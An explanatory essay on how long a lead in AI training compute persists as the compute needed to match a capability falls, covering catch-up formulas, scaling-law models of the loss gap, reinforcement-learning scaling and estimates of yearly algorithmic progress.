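# How long a lead in AI compute lasts when matching a given capability keeps getting cheaper

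## What a compute lead is and why its value might fade

A compute lead is the factor by which one AI developer's computing power exceeds a rival's. Developers use computing power, or compute, to build AI models, test ideas for new ones and serve customers. For more than a decade, the models that took the most compute to build have tended to be the most capable, so a developer with ten times a rival's compute can expect to reach a new capability first. The cost of reaching that capability then falls, often steeply, and developers who couldn't afford it at first can afford it later. How long the leader stays ahead affects the case for export controls on chips and how much time governments have to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads.

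### How compute turns into capability

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. To set the parameters, the developer trains the model on text split into short pieces called tokens. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training loss is the average loss on the training text, and test loss is the average on text the developer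 held back.

Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular product gives billions of answers, so inference can use more chips than training does.

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. With more compute, developers can train models with more parameters, on more text, or both, and the loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. The curve flattens, so each further reduction of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. This is why people in the field usually express leads as factors ("ten times") rather than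 differences.

People buy a model for what it can do rather than for its loss. Researchers test what it can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance from capabilities. Performance is a hard metric such as test loss, which improves continuously, while capabilities are the real problems a model can solve, and these may appear abruptly. A benchmark can measure either. The distinction matters when estimating the cost of catching up, because a follower can match a leader's score on one test and still have a less useful model.

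*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how far compute explains benchmark scores. It compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With developer and release period held fixed, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and about 83% with a hundred times. Among the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

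That relation is strong but loose. Mertens and colleagues also found that the same company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turn compute into score. A new flagship model also doesn't always take more training compute than the one before. A September 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series explains that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model.

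### How large the leads are

The size of a lead depends on what one counts. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%, a fivefold lead. The gap between individual companies was wider. By the same estimate, Google held about 15% of the world total and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, about a fourteenfold gap.

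A company also doesn't use all its chips to train its best model. Epoch AI notes that most of AI developers' compute spending goes to experiments. Serving customers takes another large share. In 2024, only about 45,000 of the 350,000 H100s (then Nvidia's leading AI chip) that Meta had bought were in its largest training clusters. A developer with half as many chips as a rival can train an equally large model if it is willing to leave far fewer for everything else.

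### The claim that the largest cluster wins

On one common view, whoever owns the largest cluster of chips gains a lasting lead, because each generation of models needs a much larger cluster than the last, few companies can pay for one, and power, land and permits take years to secure. Revenue from one generation then pays for the next.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner projected how large AI training clusters would become. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $500 million and was equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. He projected a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents for 2026 and one of about 100 million for 2030, which would cost over $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of US electricity production.

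Construction has so far kept close to his schedule. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September and, at that pace, would reach a million about two years later. Several companies have held the record for the largest data center, none of them for long.

Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, meaning a system that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He added in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that after AGI "having the most compute will probably still really matter". In *The Free World Must Prevail* he attributed much of the American lead to secret methods. He guessed that within a few years these might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he expected China to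 steal them unless the laboratories improved their security. His forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that open-source developers would have "a much harder time competing" also depended on methods being kept secret.

The AI Futures Project made the claim without that hedge: "in the end, it all comes down to compute". It argued that compute matters for research as well as for training runs. Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips, but researchers need chips to test their ideas for those methods. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. A country with two or four times the talent gains very little by comparison. The group concluded that strict enforcement of chip controls could give America a strong lead in 2027 that lasts to 2035 and beyond. With lax enforcement,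 it expected a slight lead that shrank to near zero by 2030.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar argument in a 2026 essay on AI leadership in 2028. It said that America and its allies were in a very strong position and that their main task was to avoid squandering it.

### Why matching a capability gets cheaper

The argument against a lasting lead is that a leader spends heavily to reach some level of capability, but the cost of reaching that level then falls. Followers reach it for a fraction of what the leader spent, and the capability the leader was selling or keeping to itself is no longer scarce.

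In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Heim and Pilz introduce their argument with this example in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and cite two trends that account for most of the drop. The computation that a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the four years. Most of the saving came from better algorithms, which halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together the two trends give a factor of about 160, while the actual cost fell by a factor of at least 200.

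ImageNet is a favourable case, however, because researchers published most of their methods for it, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, whereas the leading language-model developers have largely stopped publishing theirs. Even so, language models have followed the same course. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. The argument reached a wide public in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 seemed to catch up within months with o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that.

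Four things bring the cost down, and they do not all help the same people.

Cheaper hardware is the slowest of them and the most widely shared, since anyone who can buy the new chips benefits. Export controls are meant to limit who can buy them. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, even if chip prices stay the same. The usual estimate for language models up to 2023 is a threefold reduction each year, though MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual reduction since then. Methods also spread between rivals, who read one another's papers, query one another's models and hire one another's staff. The AI Futures Project, despite the importance it places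 on compute, thinks this is why the big companies in both countries stay within a year or so of each other.

A follower can also learn from the leader's outputs by putting many questions to the stronger model and training its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Leaders also distill their own large models into smaller ones, but only a follower can use distillation to gain capabilities it has never had. Distillation therefore threatens a lead in a way that better chips do not. Epoch AI makes the general point that a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides gain equally from the same technique.

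Price competition, the last of the four, lowers what customers pay without saving any computation. When several companies sell models of about the same ability, each has to give up some of its margin. A business that only wants to use a capability, not train a model, cares only about this price, while the leader loses money it might have spent on its next cluster. This competition starts only when somebody has caught up, or nearly. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a falling price may reflect thinner margins as well as better technology. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two in their 2025 paper *Price of Progress*. They looked only at open models, to control for the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain in algorithmic efficiency was around threefold a year, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of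 LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Some followers skip these costs. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, the follower gets the capability for little more than the cost of running the model.

### Three questions that often get confused

None of this yet settles how long a lead lasts, partly because the phrase covers three different things.

The ImageNet figures show how fast a fixed level of performance got cheaper on one task. The $5 price of a classifier in 2021 doesn't show how far that year's best image model was ahead of its nearest rival. The study by Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in two and a half years, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Cheaper methods let more developers reach a given level (the access effect), but they also give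 the largest developer more for its money (the performance effect).

A follower's lag is the time, in months or years, between the first model reaching a level of capability and a rival's model matching it. This lag can stay the same for a very long time. If followers always arrive six months late, the leader stays in first place but never keeps any particular capability to itself for longer than six months. "The lead is permanent" and "the lead lasts half a year" are then both fair descriptions, and much of the public argument is between people who have each picked one of them.

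Even a short lead may matter while it lasts. *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China trails by only three to six months through 2028. It expects America to win anyway, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of "mere months" could decide a military contest in such a period. In ordinary commerce, the value of a lead depends on the product. Pilz and colleagues point out that in trading or litigation, where one side's model works directly against the other's, a slightly better model may take most of the winnings. By contrast, they note that software for reading handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A developer with a thousand times the compute could improve on that, but hardly any customer would notice.

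## Formal models of how a lead shrinks or persists

### The arithmetic of catching up

In the simplest model, the time a follower takes to match a leader depends on how far behind the follower is in compute, how fast its compute grows, and how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

Suppose the leader has just trained a model with an amount of compute C, and the follower has only C/k. Catch-up progress cuts the compute needed for the leader's present level by a factor g each year, so after t years that level takes C/g^t. Meanwhile the follower's compute grows by a factor b each year and reaches (C/k) × b^t. The follower matches the level when these two amounts are equal:

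(C/k) × b^t = C/g^t, so (g × b)^t = k, and t = ln k / ln(g × b).

Take a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10). If g is 3, the usual estimate, and the follower adds no compute (b = 1), it needs ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years, to match the leader's current capability. If its compute also grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of the largest training runs between 2010 and 2022, the wait drops to about 10 months. With g = 16, the low end of MIRI's estimate, and the same fivefold growth, the wait is about 6 months.

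Because the catch-up time depends on the logarithms of the inputs, large changes in them alter it only modestly. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs only twice as long as one with a tenth. With g = 3 and b = 5, a leader that doubles its compute lead gains about three months. Uncertainty about g also has a limited effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates of this yearly reduction from 1 to 50, depending on the family of models. As g rises from 1 to 50, the catch-up time for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and fivefold yearly growth falls from 17 months to 5.

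The formula does not include the leader's own growth, because what the leader trains next does not change the date on which the follower reaches the leader's current level. That growth does affect how far ahead the leader is by then. If the leader's compute also grows by b a year, the ratio k stays the same, so the same calculation applies every year and the lag is constant.

If the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, the lag lengthens. Suppose g is 3, the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. The follower needs about 12.6 months to match what the leader has now. It will match what the leader has a year from now about 15 months after the leader gets there.

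### Who gets there first

Pilz and colleagues describe the same process without giving numbers. In their model, hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Combining the two conversions gives a curve from dollars invested to performance, which the paper calls compute investment efficiency. Both conversions improve every year, so the same investment buys more performance over time.

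An improvement in efficiency shifts this curve both to the left, because the same result costs less (the access effect), and upwards, because the same money buys a better result (the performance effect).

The paper follows three developers with unequal budgets as they approach a new "Capability X". At first, none of them can reach it. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual or academic group. By then, the performance effect has taken the largest investor well beyond X. Heim and Pilz call the interval before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and they expect it to be short.

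The model gives the order in which developers reach X but not the dates, which the catch-up formula can estimate. If everyone's spending stays constant, as the basic model assumes, the follower's compute grows about 1.4-fold a year, only because chips get cheaper. With g = 3, a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader reaches X about 1.6 years later, and someone who spends a ten-thousandth as much reaches it 6.4 years later.

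Pilz and colleagues think the leader's advantage narrows when performance approaches a ceiling, which may be technical or may come from the application itself. An app that recognises a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from better accuracy on rare words, and a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a stronger language model. Near a ceiling, greater compute efficiency barely improves the leader's results (the performance effect) but still helps others reach the same capability (the access effect). Steeply diminishing returns narrow the lead in a similar way, even without a hard limit. A leader can also lose its advantage by publishing its model's parameters or through espionage.

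Other conditions help a lead last. The basic model assumes constant spending and equal access to new methods, but the paper later drops both assumptions. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outsiders pay. A leader that loses its performance advantage may still keep its customers, for instance by building its chatbot into products they already use.

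Whether the leader's advantage shrinks therefore turns on the shape of the curve from compute to performance, which Pilz and colleagues leave open.

### When the gap in loss peaks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fill in the shape. "Meek" models are those trained on a small budget. The paper takes its curve from an established scaling law, in which the loss L depends on training compute C, counted in operations:

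L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because human text is not fully predictable. Ten times the compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30%, however large it is.

Two developers start level, each with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. The follower goes on spending $1,000. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year (the paper takes fivefold yearly growth in training compute and divides out hardware gains of 1.4). Both benefit from the cheaper hardware, and both benefit from better algorithms, worth a factor of 2.8 a year. The follower's effective compute, meaning its operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. The leader's grows 14-fold. If C₀ is the starting compute, the gap in loss after t years is

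1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)].

At the start the bracket is zero. The leader's term then shrinks faster, so the gap opens. But both terms are heading for zero, and once the leader is close to the floor it has little left to gain, while the follower is still improving. The gap peaks at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

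t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years.

Whatever the sum, the leader's advantage over people who still spend it peaks 3.3 years after it was state-of-the-art spending. For $1,000, the 3.3 years start in 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the paper puts the peak in the early to mid 2020s.

How long the gap takes to close depends heavily on the exponent. An older scaling law, from 2020, has 0.057 in place of 0.155, and the formula then gives about 9 years (the paper says about 10). Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson write that their conclusions don't depend much on such choices. That is true of whether the gap closes, but not of when, which a company or a government would want to know.

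With the paper's main values, the two developers compare as follows:

| Years since budgets were equal | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap in loss | Age of the frontier level the follower now has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
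| 6 | 2,100 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

A gap of 0.20 means the leader's model typically gives the correct next token about 22% more probability than the follower's does. A gap of 0.09 means about 9% more. So in year ten, the leader spends $340 million and the follower spends $1,000, and the leader's model predicts text slightly better.

Yet the lead measured in time, shown in the last column, grows every year, even though the lead measured in loss has been shrinking since the fourth year. Pilz and colleagues ask who reaches each new level first, and here it is always the leader. These three results are consistent and describe the same two developers.

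Nobody could sustain this growth in spending for very long, because another ten years at the same rate would take the leader's spending past $100 trillion. In a version of the paper's model where the leader's growth stalls after five years, the gap in loss hardly changes, because by then extra spending reduces the leader's loss very little.

### What the paper's own data show

Most people pay to run models rather than train them, so Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also model a user with a fixed budget per token. They assume that the size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, which is the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall. Developers who train efficiently increase the amount of text along with the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute to train. The user's position therefore improves much faster than a small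 developer's, and the gap reaches zero once the budget covers the best available model.

The data support this part of the argument. The paper compares any model's best MMLU-Pro score with the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and finds that the two converged quickly.

The evidence on training budgets is much weaker. With no estimates of training compute for these models, the paper used parameter counts instead. By that measure the gap looked constant or growing, but the paper describes the data as inconclusive. Parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, or distill them from large ones. The timing also fits poorly, since the training formula puts the peak gap for models of 7 billion parameters at around 2027, while the widest gap in the price data came in 2023 and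 2024. The paper gives decent evidence that buyers catch up, but so far no real evidence that small developers do.

### Is loss the right thing to measure?

The convergence matters only if loss tracks something people want. The paper links the two in two ways. The first is through benchmark scores, which follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. The difference in scores between the two developers starts small, grows large and then fades, much as the gap in loss does.

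The other link is a thought experiment in which an ideal observer reads text and checks how much probability each model gave to every token. To say with 95% confidence which model is better, the observer needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, so the number rises as the gap closes. From this, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, forecasts that users will find it increasingly hard to tell cheap models from the best ones. But the observer needs only 13 tokens at the peak gap of 0.20, and 265, less than a page, at a gap of 0.01. Real users can't see the probabilities and would need far more, but by this test the models stay distinguishable for a very long time.

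Long tasks are a more serious difficulty. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it, a slight advantage at each step builds up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that the large developer keeps its advantage longer when a task requires more correct benchmark answers in a row, up to the five they consider. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) covers much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has ln s / ln p steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of finishing 693, though the two would score less than one point apart on a benchmark of single questions.

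Sinha and colleagues tested this on a deliberately tedious task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. The formula isn't exact, because it treats the error rate as constant. In the experiment, models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reason before answering avoided this.

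*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the *Meek Models* paper, generalises the point and limits the earlier conclusion. It examines which measures of performance converge when two developers' effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. Any measure with an upper limit converges, because both developers approach that limit. A measure without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very little that people care about grows that slowly.

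Many capabilities can be measured both on a scale with a limit and on one without. The share of questions a model gets wrong can't fall below zero, so the gap between two models on this measure vanishes as both approach zero. The gap persists when measured by the number of nines in each model's reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%), which has no limit. Under the scaling law in the *Meek Models* paper, a tenfold compute lead means roughly 30% fewer errors at every date, however rare errors become.

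Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest software task that a model completes half the time. They start a frontier model and a fixed-budget model at GPT-4's level in March 2023. Under their growth rates, the fixed-budget model follows the same path at about 0.55 times the speed. After five years, the frontier model's task length is about 37 hours and the fixed-budget model's is about 2.6 hours. The two models then succeed on 99.6% and 96% of four-minute tasks, but on 87% and 41% of four-hour tasks. They describe these curves as stylised estimates and not as forecasts, but the contrast between short and long tasks doesn't depend on the exact values. Customers with four-minute tasks have little reason to pay for the frontier model, while those with week-long tasks have good reason to.

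In a contest, only the margin over the opponent counts. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* reports that in the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time.

The result in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) closely resembles a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with ten times its opponent's compute wins 10 times out of 11, whether the two have ten units and one or ten billion and one billion. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a compute lead no longer matters for beating humans, but it still matters for beating other chess programs.

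The choice of measure also changes what export controls can achieve. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls only delay a rival where a capability has a natural limit, but can sustain a lasting gap where it has none.

### Training that goes beyond human text

The *Meek Models* scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that models converge because larger ones learn rarer and narrower skills from the text until little is left to learn. They acknowledge one weakness, which is that few tokens depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned its rules may have almost the same loss as one that hasn't.

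They are also unsure whether their model holds under reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and it lets them choose what the system learns instead of relying on whatever the training text contains.

Later experiments suggest that returns to compute diminish in reinforcement learning as well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve in compute and level off. A follower using the same training recipe as the leader therefore closes in on it, as the *Meek Models* argument predicts. But different recipes level off at different heights. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from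 52% to 61% of problems solved. A follower that doesn't know the better recipe stays below the leader however much compute it adds.

It is also unclear how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it learned from text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared its solutions before and after. After training, the model used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.2. On many tasks, especially in mathematics, it solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. Training seems to have made the model more likely to use strategies it already had.

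Other results suggest that training may also add new strategies. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original. On a puzzle the original model almost always failed, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. But 16 attempts is a small sample, and Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare strategies more common could produce gains of this kind without adding any new ones. If that is mostly what happens, what models can learn from text still limits their capabilities, and the *Meek Models* argument holds in a weaker form. If developers can keep adding skills that human text doesn't contain, there is no fixed limit at which followers would catch up.

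### Where the followers' progress comes from

So far g has been the same for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that. An earlier estimate had put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Using experiments on small models and a literature survey, the paper could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest appears only with large amounts of compute. Over eleven years, the earlier estimate works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the small-scale gain to at most 1.5. With constant spending and hardware gains of 1.4 a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 1.8 years to match the leader's current capability at the faster rate and 3 years at the slower one. The experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so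 the finding applies much more to academics and hobbyists than to a company like DeepSeek.

Companies of similar size also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimated how efficiently each major developer turned compute into benchmark scores, compared with small developers. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times. These figures include the effects of everything particular to a company, including its data and any stronger models it could learn from. In the catch-up formula, these differences directly change k, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and ten times its efficiency isn't behind.

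*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiment compute and allows for new ideas getting harder to find as the field advances. In that model, the developers with the most experiment compute produce much of the progress that later helps their followers, and g would fall if they stopped.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of a leader and a follower. Each month the follower advances through its own research, at a steady speed a, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap G. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after ln(1 + dG/a)/d months. This is always longer than the catch-up formula predicts, which is six months for a follower six months behind, because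 the follower depends on its own research for the last stretch.

A follower needs longer than its current lag to catch a leader that has stopped, and how much longer depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own. Gan borrows two judgements from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is four to eight months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch a stopped leader. With a six-month lag, these imply that diffusion from the leader supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The share is 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. These shares are calculated from the assumed numbers, and nobody has measured them. In the six-month case, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its former pace and never lose first place, though its margin would shrink. A follower can therefore stay six months behind for years and still be far from able to lead.

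## How fast the training compute for a given score has fallen

The catch-up formula depends on g, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability level falls each year. Researchers disagree widely about its value. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. The low and high figures cover different periods and measure different things.

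### The threefold estimate

Most later work cites the figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for 231 language models on three standard collections of text, and recorded each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters (N) and number of training tokens (D).

Over those years models got bigger, learned from more text and used better methods, all at the same time. To separate the effects, Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law:

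L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, so a model published t years after a reference date counts as if it had N × e^(pt) parameters and D × e^(qt) tokens. They fitted p, q and the other constants to the recorded losses. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, better methods make effective compute grow at the rate p + q, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

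They tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested each on results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives almost the same range, 2 to 6, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

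Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they have no compelling evidence that a developer could use every modern method to match a very large model with an extremely small one. They also found that compute contributed more than methods, with growth in models and training text accounting for 60–95% of the improvement.

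The estimate leaves out post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on text, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length. It can't separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text. It also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date, which the lead author, Anson Ho, now calls clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit may attribute the effects of compute to methods, or the reverse. Ho cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

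### Measuring catch-up directly

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much improvements in methods contribute to progress in general. At the frontier, this is how much further the leading developers would get each year if their compute stayed fixed. The answer depends on hypotheticals, such as what a 2012 method would have achieved with 2023's compute. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, because once one developer has reached a level, we can see how much compute later developers need to reach it.

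How long a lead lasts depends on the rate of catch-up, which can be faster or slower than progress at the frontier. It can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on text the leader's model generated. It can be slower if returns to compute diminish so steeply at the frontier that better methods are worth more there.

In December 2025, MIRI's Aaron Scher measured how fast the training compute needed for a given score fell, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute estimates from Epoch AI, kept those that Epoch rates as confident or likely, and corrected a few that looked wrong. For capability, he used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, he listed the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. He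 then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period they cover | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
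| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6-fold |

The median of these slopes is a 16-fold fall each year. Scher also averaged the logarithms, using weights he chose by judgement and giving no weight to scores of 50 and above, where each line joins only two models. The result was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Without the strange result at 45 points, the same weights give about 25-fold.

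As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10²³, an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold per year. Both models come from one company, so the reduction isn't due to an efficient company catching up with a less efficient one.

Scher treats the fitted numbers with caution. His overall estimate is that the training compute needed for a given score falls 20-fold each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

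### Objections to the method

The lines are based on very few models, and a line can be far too steep if its first model used an unusually large amount of compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used so much compute, not because anyone had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week, but the method counts it as progress by later developers.

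One commenter on the post argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely considered inefficient for their size, accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. It would still help to report separate rates, as the commenter suggested, for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because an inefficient leader is easier to catch.

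The data also lack many of the most important models, because the leading American companies rarely disclose their training compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute. Including it would make that line less steep. The commenter, however, expected such gaps to hide faster progress more often than slower progress, so the direction of the error is unclear. The bias is easier to see at the bottom of the index, where GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest of these before it.

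Later models' test scores may also overstate their ability, because developers tune models to popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training text over time. Scher acknowledged both limitations. The index also gives weight to skills such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, and this further inflates recent models' scores.

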